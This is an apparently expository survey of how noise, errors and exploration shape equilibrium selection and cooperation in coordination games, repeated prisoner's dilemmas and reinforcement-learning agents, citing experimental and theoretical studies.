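A player can exploit this by being harder to satisfy. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, two players want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Each gets 2 from its favourite and 1 from the other. With $f_i(U_i)=U_i$ for both players, both outcomes are stochastically stable. If the football fan subtracts 0.1 from its payoff before deciding whether to explore, only football is stochastically stable. Here the player who explores more readily gets its preferred outcome, whereas in van Damme and Weibull's example the group that never erred got its preferred outcome. The results differ because the football fan explores less at its preferred outcome, while the error-prone group errs equally often at both conventions.

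The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Players must see everyone's actions and must be able to draw any belief on a finite grid.
- The softmax temperature and the test tolerance must be small and the grid fine, so that sound beliefs imply near-equilibrium play.
- Epochs must be long enough to make a wrong test result even rarer than all players exploring at once.
- Every player must always have some belief available that is wrong about the others and leads to play that contradicts their beliefs. Yang and Wu show that this holds when players have enough different softmax replies and the tolerance is small.

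The theorem can require extremely long epochs. To guarantee play within 0.1 of equilibrium in the stag hunt, its conditions require a tolerance of about 0.0001. With $\xi$ at 0.01, the formula then gives epochs of more than ten billion rounds. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the rule might work with far shorter epochs, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

| Noise rule | What it selects | In the stag hunt |
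|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors, two actions | Risk-dominant equilibrium | Hare |
| Log-linear learning | Highest potential | Hare |
| Imitation with aspirations | Depends on the aspiration level | Stag or hare |
| Robson and Vega-Redondo's imitation | Payoff-dominant equilibrium | Stag |
| Pradelski and Young's trial and error | Highest total payoff | Stag |
| Episodic hypothesis testing | Highest minimum payoff (with $f_i(U_i)=U_i$) | Stag |

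### How people err

Laboratory experiments give some support to both kinds of theory. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found that 96% of decisions on a network were best replies to recent play, and that people deviated less often when they stood to lose more by it. This fits the theories based on losses.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 people play a game in groups of 20 for 200 rounds. Each group contained two types of player who preferred different conventions. Over 92% of choices were best replies. How often players deviated depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation, which fits neither uniform errors nor softmax. In one version of the game, when everyone's best reply was the first type's favourite action, that type deviated 2% of the time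 and the other type 21%. Some players said afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current convention.

The two studies disagree about whether the frequency of deviations depends on how much payoff a player gives up by deviating. Lim and Neary point out that half of the treatments in the other study had only six payoff levels, while all of theirs had 80, which makes such a relationship easier to detect. Their subjects also had reason to send signals because they repeatedly met the same people, whereas software that explores by a fixed rule would not send signals. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, another laboratory study, experienced players settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other was risk-dominant. How they reacted to deviations also casts doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance.

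### How long selection takes

Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four time scales. In the short run, a population stays near where it started, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it reaches an equilibrium that depends on its starting point. Stochastic stability describes the last stage, which they call the ultralong run, when noise moves the population between equilibria often enough that the starting point no longer matters.

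Making errors rarer at a good equilibrium does not help a population reach it. If the 21 hunters err 5% of the time at hare and their errors at stag become 1,000 times rarer, they will spend nearly all their time at stag in the long run, but they will take just as long to leave hare.

Very small groups can take a long time to settle into their long-run behavior too. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, studied three players with a 1% error rate everywhere, but varied which action a player was likely to take when it erred. At the risk-dominant equilibrium, an erring player nearly always switched actions, while at the other equilibrium it switched once in 100,000 errors. In the long run, the group spent 71% of its time at the equilibrium that was not risk-dominant, but the simulations took over 100 million periods to approach that share.

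Softmax errors can end stag hunting thousands of times sooner than errors made at a constant rate. Suppose the 21 hunters revise one at a time, each about once a round, at a temperature of 0.2. When all of them hunt stag, a hunter who revises switches to hare 0.7% of the time. After a few have switched, hunting stag is worth less to the others, so they switch more often. Stag hunting lasts about 230 rounds on average, according to Blume's transition rates. It would last about 1.5 million rounds if the error rate stayed at 0.7% regardless of how many hunters had switched.

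Binmore and Samuelson's imitators can also leave an equilibrium quickly, because others may copy a single error, as in the Moran process.

Local interaction can speed up the change even more. Ellison noted in 1993 that waiting times depend heavily on who meets whom, and Lim and Neary note that populations on networks typically settle much faster than randomly mixing ones. Suppose the 21 hunters stand in a circle and each responds only to its two neighbours. Hare is the better reply if even one neighbour hunted hare last period. At an error rate of 1%, the first mistake comes after about five periods on average, and hare hunting spreads around the whole circle within another 20. Leaving stag took about 21 million periods without the circle.

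Returning to stag is even harder on the circle because a single remaining hare hunter can convert its neighbours, so all 21 agents must err at once. If the payoff for hare were 1.9 instead of 3, stag would be risk-dominant and would spread from neighbour to neighbour in the same way. Whether a network helps cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs.

Contagion of this kind also limits Bergin and Lipman's result. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi proved in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that with local interaction, for any given pattern of error rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected once the population is large enough. On the circle, for example, if hunters err with probability $e^a$ at stag and $e$ at hare, the chance of leaving stag is roughly proportional to $e^a$ and the chance of leaving hare to $e^N$. Stag is selected only if $a$ is larger than $N$, so for any fixed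 $a$, hare is selected in a large enough circle.

Agents that can coordinate their moves may escape the worse equilibrium quickly. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, assumes that agents occasionally agree to switch together when this benefits all of them, and that these joint moves are more likely than individual mistakes that lower an agent's own payoff. For example, two hare hunters who switch to stag together each gain 1 in payoff. In two-player games, his method ranks equilibria by efficiency first and uses risk dominance only to break ties.

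Joint moves can also shorten the time agents take to move from one equilibrium to another. Someone who hunts stag alone by mistake gets nothing and has reason to stop, so a series of such mistakes is unlikely. If two hunters switch together and gain, they have reason to continue, which gives the others time to respond. Sellers who raise their prices together can gain in the same way, so agents that can coordinate their experiments might find collusion sooner than agents that experiment alone.

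## Cooperative strategies that survive errors in repeated games

So far, an error in a repeated game has meant adopting the wrong strategy for the whole game. An agent can also keep its strategy but play the wrong action in a single round. Whether cooperation survives that mistake depends on how the two strategies respond to it and to each other's responses.

### What one slip does

Two players are cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, when one defects by accident. The table shows what follows if neither player makes another mistake. The first letter in each pair is the move of the player who made the mistake.

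| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two grim-trigger players | Two WSLS players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slip | CC | CC | CC |
| The slip | DC | DC | DC |
| One round later | CD | DD | DD |
| Two rounds later | DC | DD | CC |
| Three rounds later | CD | DD | CC |

The tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 each. Only another slip can end this. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by mistake, cooperation resumes. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until a further slip starts the alternation again. Any slip by either player ends the current phase, so all three phases last equally long on average, but the pair enters the alternating phase twice as often as either of the others. In the long run each player averages

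$$\tfrac14(3) + \tfrac12(2.5) + \tfrac14(1) = 2.25.$$

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the general formula for the average payoff, $(R+S+T+P)/4$, which does not depend on the error rate. Rarer errors make each phase last longer but don't change the share of rounds spent in each phase.

When one WSLS player defects by mistake, it gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. The slip lowers the pair's combined payoff by 5 over two rounds, so if each player slips with probability $\varepsilon$, each averages about $3-5\varepsilon$ per round. At a slip rate of 1% that is 2.95, compared with 1.04 for two players using the memory-one version of grim trigger, who return to cooperation only if both slip at once.

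Generous tit-for-tat also recovers from slips. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it forgives a defection with probability $q$. A slip therefore starts a run of $1/q$ defections on average, counting the slip itself. Each defection lowers the pair's total payoff by 1, so each player averages about $3-\varepsilon/q$, or 2.97 when $q$ is 1/3 and the slip rate $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Imhof and colleagues describe generous tit-for-tat as less efficient than WSLS at correcting mistakes, but with these payoffs that is true only if $q$ is below 1/5.

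A strategy that is too generous can be exploited. A player who defects once on purpose gains 2, but its partner retaliates in the next round with probability $1-q$, and the player then loses 3. Without discounting, the defection is unprofitable only if $q$ is below 1/3.

### When WSLS resists always defect

Against a player who always defects, WSLS cooperates and gets 0, defects and gets 1, then cooperates again. The defector gets $T$ and $P$ in turn, while two WSLS players get $R$ every round. Without discounting, WSLS therefore resists always defect if

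$$2R > T+P.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the comparison becomes

$$\frac{T+\gamma P}{1-\gamma^2} < \frac{R}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

Bertrand and colleagues found this condition for WSLS among Q-learners that rarely explore. The same condition determines whether a player gains by defecting once or by always defecting, because WSLS cooperates every second round against a constant defector.

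With the textbook payoffs, $2R$ and $T+P$ both equal 6, and slips give defection the advantage. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports average payoffs for a slip rate of 0.1%. Against a WSLS player, always defect earns 2.999 and WSLS earns 2.995. Against a defector, always defect earns 1.003 and WSLS earns 0.504, so defectors do better in any mixture of the two strategies. If $T$ is 4 instead of 5, a defector averages about 2.5 against WSLS and cannot invade.

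Many studies use a simpler version of the dilemma, the donation game, in which a player can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit $b$. WSLS resists the always-defect strategy if $b$ is more than twice $c$, and is risk-dominant if $b$ is more than three times $c$.

### How slips break ties

Without slips, many cooperative strategies earn the same payoff, as grim trigger and always cooperate do. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed how mutants can exploit such ties. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earns as much as tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its partner from then on. Tit-for-tat ends up alternating defections with it and averages 2.5 per round, while tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate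 against the single defection and averages nearly 3. Tit-for-two-tats therefore earns more than the resident tit-for-tat players when a few suspicious players are present. When the future matters enough, every pure strategy, including always defect, is vulnerable to some combination of mutants.

When players sometimes make mistakes, every sequence of moves happens sometimes, so how a strategy responds to a defection affects its payoff. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit-for-tat fails this test because a player whose tit-for-tat partner has just defected by mistake averages 2.5 per round by retaliating but 3 by forgiving, so forgiving is better once $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. A modified version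 of tit-for-tat passes, but so does always defect, so errors make stability possible without necessarily favouring cooperation.

Contrite tit-for-tat is one modification that works. It tracks each player's standing. A player that defects falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not. It regains good standing by cooperating. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. After a slip, the partner defects once while the player who slipped cooperates, and then both cooperate. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) report in *The logic of contrition* that it invades groups of defectors just as well as tit-for-tat does and copes with slips far better. It also works at the textbook payoffs, where WSLS fails. A deliberate defection gains 2 in the current round and loses 3 in the next, so contrite tit-for-tat deters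 it when $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3.

Slips can have the same effect in larger groups. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) considers players who contribute to a shared fund only if enough of the others did so in the last round. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable without slips, however many contributors it requires, but all of them can be with rare slips and a high enough chance of another round.

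### Fudenberg and Maskin's argument for efficiency

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, argued that noise and evolution together favour cooperation. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explained this with a strategy that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and defects forever if anyone breaks the pattern. With the payoffs used here, two such players receive an average payoff of 2. Without mistakes, no mutant can do better against them, because breaking the pattern leads to permanent defection.

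With slips, the pattern eventually breaks by accident, and a mutant can take advantage of what follows:

1. It behaves exactly like the residents until the pattern breaks.
2. It then cooperates for one round as a signal.
3. If its partner also cooperates in that round, it cooperates from then on. Otherwise it defects forever, as a resident would.

Against a resident, the signal lowers the mutant's payoff by 1 in a single round, which doesn't change its long-run average. Two mutants who meet get 3 per round after the signal, while a resident gets 1, so the mutants spread. Similar mutants can invade any strategy that leads to inefficient play after some sequence of moves, even if that play is only a punishment. A stable strategy therefore can't punish so harshly that both players would gain by stopping, and when punishments are mild, players risk little by proposing something better.

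Bernergård (2010) summarizes the conditions in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*. Two players are in symmetric positions and see each other's actual moves. Their strategies have finitely many internal states, which guarantees that a worst history exists. Players do not discount the future, and mistakes are so rare that they only break ties. Under these conditions, if one pair of payoffs gives the highest total, as mutual cooperation does here, every stable strategy must achieve it. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that such strategies exist, and later extended the result to small positive discount and error rates.

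The result is weaker when several ways of dividing the payoffs are efficient. In one of Maskin's examples, players settle on 2 each although they could share a total of 5. If one deviates, play moves permanently to an outcome that gives one player 4 and the other 1. That punishment is efficient, so a mutant cannot move play to an outcome that is better for both players. Efficiency here counts only the players' payoffs, so the efficient outcome for two sellers may be the monopoly price.

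Boyd's finding that always defect can be stable is consistent with this result because signalling lowers a player's payoff when players discount the future. Without slips, the share of grim-trigger players needed to outdo defectors falls from 1/17 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 to 1/197 when it is 0.99. Always defect can resist a sufficiently rare mutant at either value, but its invasion barrier shrinks towards zero as players become more patient.

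Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, built a stricter test from this idea. A strategy passes if it can always repel mutants up to some fixed share of the population, whatever mixture of strategies the mutants use, however patient the players are and however rare mistakes are. Always defect and grim trigger fail, and so does every strategy that never forgives. A symmetric strategy, which responds the same way whichever player defected, can pass only if it returns to almost full cooperation after any history. WSLS passes if $2R$ exceeds $T+P$. But Dal Bó and Pujals acknowledge that experiments with people have given WSLS little support.

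### Indirect invasions and endless cycles

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that in repeated games with discounting, every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly if the game is likely enough to continue. In an indirect invasion, a mutant that earns the same as the residents spreads by chance, and its presence gives a second mutant an advantage.

The standard example starts with a population playing tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators earn the same in this population, so their share can drift upwards. Defectors could not have invaded the original population, but they do well against unconditional cooperators. With $T$ at 4 and a 75% chance of another round, defectors earn more than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than five-ninths of the population. Cooperation can return in a similar way. Suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a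 population of defectors, because it defects as long as they do. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can get the suspicious players to cooperate, and so it spreads.

*No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes simulations of this process with the same payoffs and continuation probability. Strategies were small programs with no limit on the number of internal states, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation. The populations kept moving between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in populations of more than 500 agents, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Allowing more sophisticated strategies doesn't prevent the cycles, so García and van Veelen argue that cooperation depends more on how mutations arise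 than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

Their theorem depends on ties, and slips break the tie at the first step of the path. By Imhof and colleagues' formulas, always cooperate earns nearly 3 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns only 2.25 against itself. Unconditional cooperators then spread through a tit-for-tat population by selection instead of by chance. A WSLS population resists them much better, because a WSLS player that slips against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and keeps defecting until the next slip, so the cooperator averages only about 1.5.

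Even with slips, some strategies have nearly equal payoffs. A mutant might behave differently from the residents only after three particular slips in a row, which happen about once in a million rounds at a 1% slip rate. Its payoff would be almost the same as theirs, so it could still spread by luck in a finite population.

### What evolved in simulations

In simulations published in 1992, Nowak and Sigmund let strategies that respond only to the partner's last move compete in a mixed population. Tit-for-tat enabled cooperation to replace defection, but generous tit-for-tat then replaced tit-for-tat. In 1993 they added mutation and strategies that also respond to a player's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) outperformed tit-for-tat in these simulations because it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators.

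Imhof and colleagues calculated the long-run outcome for a Moran process with rare mutations and slips. In large populations with only tit-for-tat and always defect, tit-for-tat wins. If unconditional cooperators are added, always defect wins instead, because unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat and defectors then replace them. If win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is also available, it wins when the benefit of cooperation is more than twice the cost. Without tit-for-tat, the benefit would have to be at least three times the cost. Tit-for-tat lowers the threshold because it can invade a population of defectors, after which WSLS can take over.

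They also added generous tit-for-tat with a 10% chance of forgiving a defection. The table shows the share of time that a population of 10,000 would spend with each strategy. The "always cooperate" strategy never reaches 0.1%.

| Benefit divided by cost | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 63.3% | 0.4% |
| 2.0 | 30.3% | 0.3% | 67.4% | 2.0% |
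| 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 94.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Generous tit-for-tat sustains cooperation at benefit-to-cost ratios where WSLS cannot, but only if, in the donation game, it forgives defections with a probability $q < 1-c/b$. At a ratio of 1.5 this limit is exactly one third, and when the strategy forgives a third of defections, the population spends 95% of its time at always defect.

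*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) found far more cooperation by simulating larger populations with more frequent mutation. In each generation, every agent picks one random partner for an infinitely repeated game. Most agents then compare their total payoff with that of another random agent, and are more likely to copy that agent's strategy if it earned more. The rest mutate by drawing an entirely new strategy.

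A memory-one strategy in this model consists of four probabilities of cooperating. When an agent mutates, each probability has a one-third chance of being 0.0001, a one-third chance of being 0.9999, and otherwise takes a random value in between. Because no probability is exactly 0 or 1, every agent occasionally does something unusual. Mutation also favors nearly deterministic rules like tit-for-tat or WSLS. Without this bias, many games stayed at low payoffs.

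With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.01%, cooperation failed in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 agents and a rate of 1%, memory-one strategies, which remember only the previous round, reached the maximum payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts tested. They often failed to reach it in the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Strategies that remember two rounds reached the maximum in all 289 games tested, including snowdrift games.

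Cooperation survived even when its benefit barely exceeded its cost. In a donation game with a cost of about 95% of the benefit, the median payoff for memory-two strategies was 54% of the maximum with 100 agents, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) cannot explain this, since it works only when the cost is below half the benefit. At a cost of 99% of the benefit, memory-one strategies failed to cooperate in populations of fewer than about 2,500, but reached 91% of the maximum payoff with 100,000 agents. Cooperation collapsed in all populations tested when the cost rose from 99.7% to 99.8% of the benefit.

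Nowak's explanation is again that populations usually lose cooperation when their strategies drift towards being too lenient, which lets defectors in. In a large population, mutation slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies. It also supplies the strategies needed to escape defection. With a cost of 95% and moderate selection, spells of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutations were very rare, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.5%. Populations can therefore keep cycling in and out of cooperation, as García and van Veelen found, and still cooperate most of the time. With stronger selection, populations of 1,000 agents cooperated over 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.03% and 4%.

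The results depend on how noisy the agents are. When Nowak raised the minimum chance of an unusual move from 0.01% to about 1%, payoffs fell in some games. Very strong selection also trapped populations in defection, because agents almost never copied anyone who earned less. An operator who always copies the top earner might therefore prevent cooperation from starting.

### Misreading and taking turns

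For tit-for-tat and WSLS, misreading the partner's last move has the same effect as accidentally playing the wrong move in the next round, because both strategies respond to cooperation and defection with opposite moves. If one of two cooperating WSLS players mistakes the other's cooperation for defection, it defects in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate again.

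Boerlijst and colleagues point out that contrite tit-for-tat is vulnerable to misread moves because it relies on the players agreeing about who is in good standing. Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate, but Bob thinks Alice defected. Bob retaliates and considers this justified. Alice knows that she cooperated, so she regards his defection as unprovoked and retaliates. Bob sees that as a new offence. They end up taking turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would, and neither shows contrition because both believe they are in good standing.

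Misreading can also remove protection against exploitation. Without errors, a partner can never get more than one defection ahead of tit-for-tat, so the two have equal long-run payoffs. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this generally fails when players misread moves. If tit-for-tat misreads 5% of a constant defector's moves as cooperation, it averages 0.95 while the defector averages 1.2.

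These strategies are also designed for games in which both players move at once, whereas software agents often respond to each other in turn. When players alternate, WSLS cannot correct mistakes. Each player cooperates if its own last move matched the other's, so after one slip the players cooperate on only a third of their moves, repeating a cycle of two defections and one cooperation until someone slips again.

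*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compared 26 strategies for games in which players take turns. The most successful, Forgiver, responds to a defection by defecting once and then tries to restore cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found that when moves alternate and players make errors, every memory-one strategy that sustains full cooperation has to choose at random after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable. In its simulations, however, populations often cooperated only somewhat less than when players moved simultaneously.

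## Exploration by reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

The strategies in the previous section were fully specified before play began. A reinforcement learner learns its strategy during play from payoffs that depend on a partner who is also learning and exploring. Each exploratory move therefore disturbs play both when it happens and through what the partner learns from it.

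### Why learners drift from stag to hare

If two epsilon-greedy learners in the stag hunt both rate stag highest and explore by choosing between the two actions at random, each hunts hare with probability $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate. Stag is the better choice as long as the partner hunts hare less than a quarter of the time, so learners with accurate estimates would keep rating stag highest at any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5.

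But their estimates are not that accurate. Suppose the learners care only about the current round, have a learning rate of 0.1, and estimate stag's value at 4 and hare's at 3. Whenever the partner explores hare, stag yields nothing and the learner's estimate for stag falls by a tenth. After three such rounds in a row, the estimate is 2.92 and the learner switches to hare. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the chance of this in any given three rounds is one in 8,000, so it will eventually happen. A single successful stag hunt would make the learner switch back, but it now tries stag only once in 20 rounds on average. By then the partner has usually hunted stag alone several times and switched to hare as well.

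Returning to stag is much harder, because once both learners hunt hare, one that tries stag finds its partner doing the same only one time in 20. Repeated failures push the estimate for stag towards zero, and raising it from there to above 3 would take 14 successes in a row. A smaller learning rate slows the drift without changing its direction. At 0.01, leaving stag takes 29 failures in a row, and returning takes 138 successes in a row.

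Epsilon-greedy learners that explore heavily at first and then less over time end up playing hare, like softmax learners whose temperature falls slowly. If the payoff for hare were 1.9, the same schedule would lead them to play stag, because the early random phase favours the risk-dominant action, which would then be stag.

An older remedy, hysteretic Q-learning, uses a smaller learning rate for payoffs below the learner's current estimate than for payoffs above it. With rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the estimated payoff for stag settles near 3.6 even when the partner chooses at random, so the learner leaves the random phase hunting stag. But it also keeps hunting stag with any partner who does so more than about 23% of the time. With a partner who hunts stag 30% of the time, it earns 1.2 per round, when hunting hare would earn 3.

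A more recent approach makes agents explore less when they are doing well, which selects stag under the belief-testing rule described earlier. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* extends that rule to games whose state changes over time and to players who see only noisy signals of what others do, such as their own payoffs. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter that saw only its own payoffs would learn about its partner only in the rare rounds when it tried stag, since hare yields 3 whatever the partner does.

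### When noisy estimates favour stag

Noise can also help learners escape from hare. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, learners moved to stag sooner when each update used less data and was therefore noisier. Their stag hunt was easier, since hare earns 2 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter, which makes stag risk-dominant. The two players shared one table of estimates, explored at a constant rate of 0.1, and updated the table after each batch of $B$ rounds.

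Write $R$ for the payoff from hunting stag together, $S$ for hunting it alone, $T$ for hunting hare next to a stag hunter and $P$ for hunting hare together. For rare exploration and batches that still contain many exploratory moves, the rates at which the learners leave each equilibrium are roughly

$$\text{leaving stag: } \exp\left[-\frac{B(R-T)^2}{\alpha(T-P)^2}\right], \qquad \text{leaving hare: } \exp\left[-\frac{B(P-S)^2}{\alpha(R-S)^2}\right].$$

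Under the formulas, learners spend more time at stag than at hare whenever stag is risk-dominant, and they can do so even when it is not. In the game with bold and cautious agents, hare's payoff was 3 against a stag hunter and 2 against a hare hunter, so hare was risk-dominant. The exponent is $-B/\alpha$ for leaving stag and $-B/(4\alpha)$ for leaving hare, so these learners would still spend more time at stag.

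This happens because learners' estimates are least reliable for the action they seldom try. When they play hare, that action is stag, which pays 0 or 4, so a lucky batch can raise its estimate a lot. When they play stag, it is hare, which pays 2 or 3, so its estimate moves less. Each batch shifts an estimate by the same fraction, however few exploratory rounds it contains. The two learners above that drifted to hare update after every round, so their estimate of a rarely tried action rarely changes. They also have separate tables, so one can switch while the other does not.

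### The prisoner's dilemma without memory

A learner without memory keeps one estimate for each action. It cannot punish a defection, because it does not condition its choice on earlier moves. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, but learners may take a long time to reach it and may not stay there.

In 2007, Waltman and Kaymak applied stochastic stability to reinforcement learners with a learning rate of one who ignore the future. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, extended the analysis to other learning rates, for players who explore their options sufficiently and then stop experimenting. A closed-form condition on the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether these players learn to cooperate or defect. The results also cover two players who differ in how they learn or experiment. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*,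 found that only mutual defection is stochastically stable if players explore without regard to their estimates of each action's value, as in epsilon-greedy exploration.

The exploration rule can matter because learners without memory keep cooperating only until they learn that defection has a higher payoff. Suppose two learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, give future rounds no weight, and estimate the value of cooperation at 3 and of defection at 1. An epsilon-greedy learner occasionally tries defection regardless of its estimates. Each attempt yields 5, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it rates defection higher after seven attempts. A softmax learner with a temperature of 0.1 would take about 500 million rounds on average to try defection once.

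Discovering that defection pays does not necessarily end cooperation for good. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two epsilon-greedy learners who each have two dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If $g$ is 1.8, each gets 3.60 when both contribute and 2 when neither does. A player who keeps the money while the other contributes gets 3.80, and the contributor gets 1.80. The learners can go through a cycle:

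1. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defection and gets 3.80, so the estimate for defection slowly rises above the one for cooperation.
2. One of them starts to defect. Cooperation now pays the other only 1.80, and it soon defects too.
3. Both get 2 per round. They defect in nearly every round, so the estimate for defection falls quickly.
4. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate still largely reflects the time when both cooperated. It soon becomes the higher one again, and both go back to cooperating.

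Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In their simulations, which used an exploration rate of 0.1 and high starting estimates, the learners settled on mutual defection only when $g$ was low. To explain this, they analysed the case where each update is very small and both players start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if

$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

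The limit is 0.67 when $g$ is 1.8 and 0.18 when $g$ is 1.2. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the paper's formula for time spent cooperating gives 99% in the first game and 86% in the second. Below the limit, learners can still end up defecting if their starting estimates are unfavourable. If the players start with different estimates, the process can be chaotic, but it stays near a similar point.

Geng and colleagues derived the same limit, $1-\sqrt{c/b}$, for the donation game. They attribute this cooperation to too little exploration and biased estimates, since each player would still earn more by defecting. More exploration ends the cooperation by keeping the estimate for cooperating up to date. Updating the estimates for both actions at the same speed also ends it, and Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners designed this way stop playing dominated strategies. If the learners are sellers,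 buyers would want either change. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) also reports temporary cooperation and oscillations among learners that use softmax.

### From always defect to WSLS

Learners that remember one round can sustain cooperation as a real equilibrium by playing win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), provided that they value the future enough. They still have to learn to do so, and Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from always defecting to this equilibrium, even without exploring, if the estimates they haven't yet tested start high enough.

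Suppose the payoffs are $T=4$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The learners begin by defecting in every situation.

1. Each round of mutual defection pays 1, so the estimate for defecting again falls towards 10. When it drops below the estimate for cooperating in that situation, both players cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls towards 19.5. When it drops below the estimate for cooperating there, both keep cooperating.
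3. Continued cooperation pays 3 per round, and its estimate rises towards 30. The players still defect after one of them has cooperated alone, so they are now using WSLS.

The proof requires the initial estimate for cooperating to be between 10 and 19.5 after mutual defection and between 19.5 and 30 after mutual cooperation. The second estimate must also be higher than the initial estimate for defecting after mutual defection. A programmer can simply set these values in a table but not in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agents play at random for a while first. In this game, that brings every estimate for defection to 25 and every estimate for cooperation to 24. These values don't meet the proof's conditions, but without further exploration they lead to WSLS by the same steps.

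Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore a little, and they saw similar behaviour in experiments with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. But in their model both players use the same table, so they always change strategy in the same round. If the learners were separate, one could try to cooperate at the first stage while the other still defects. The cooperator would get 0 and might lower its estimate of the value of cooperating so far that it doesn't try again.

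### Exploration that never stops

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) gave each player its own Q-table and kept the learning and exploration rates constant. They argue that pricing algorithms in use probably need to keep exploring because market conditions change. They therefore measured the share of time two learners spend on each pair of strategies, as in the theory of stochastic stability.

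Exploratory moves can by chance make a player appear to follow another strategy for long enough that its partner learns the best reply to that strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that if the learning rate is small enough, players keep returning to every pair of strategies that are each a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the share of time spent on each pair approaches a value that does not depend on where the players start. The proof only covers learning rates below a bound, which is at most about 0.0003 at the discount factors they simulated. Most of their simulations used rates of 0.1 to 0.2, so the evidence for learners with those rates comes from the simulations.

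They predict which equilibrium the learners will spend most of their time in by comparing how hard each one is to leave. A learner leaves when it comes to rate the wrong action higher in at least one of the four situations. This is most likely in the situation where its estimates for the two actions are closest, so they use the smallest gap between estimates to measure the barrier to leaving.

Suppose $T=1$, $R=0.8$, $P=0.1$, $S=0$ and the exploration rate is 0.1. A partner whose strategy is to always defect then defects 95% of the time. Defecting earns 0.1 more than cooperating when the partner defects and 0.2 more when the partner cooperates, so the gap in value between the two actions is $0.95(0.1)+0.05(0.2)=0.105$ in every situation. For two WSLS players, the gap is smallest after both have made the same move, when it is $0.5535\gamma-0.195$. With $\gamma=0.8$, this is 0.248, more than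 twice the gap for always defect.

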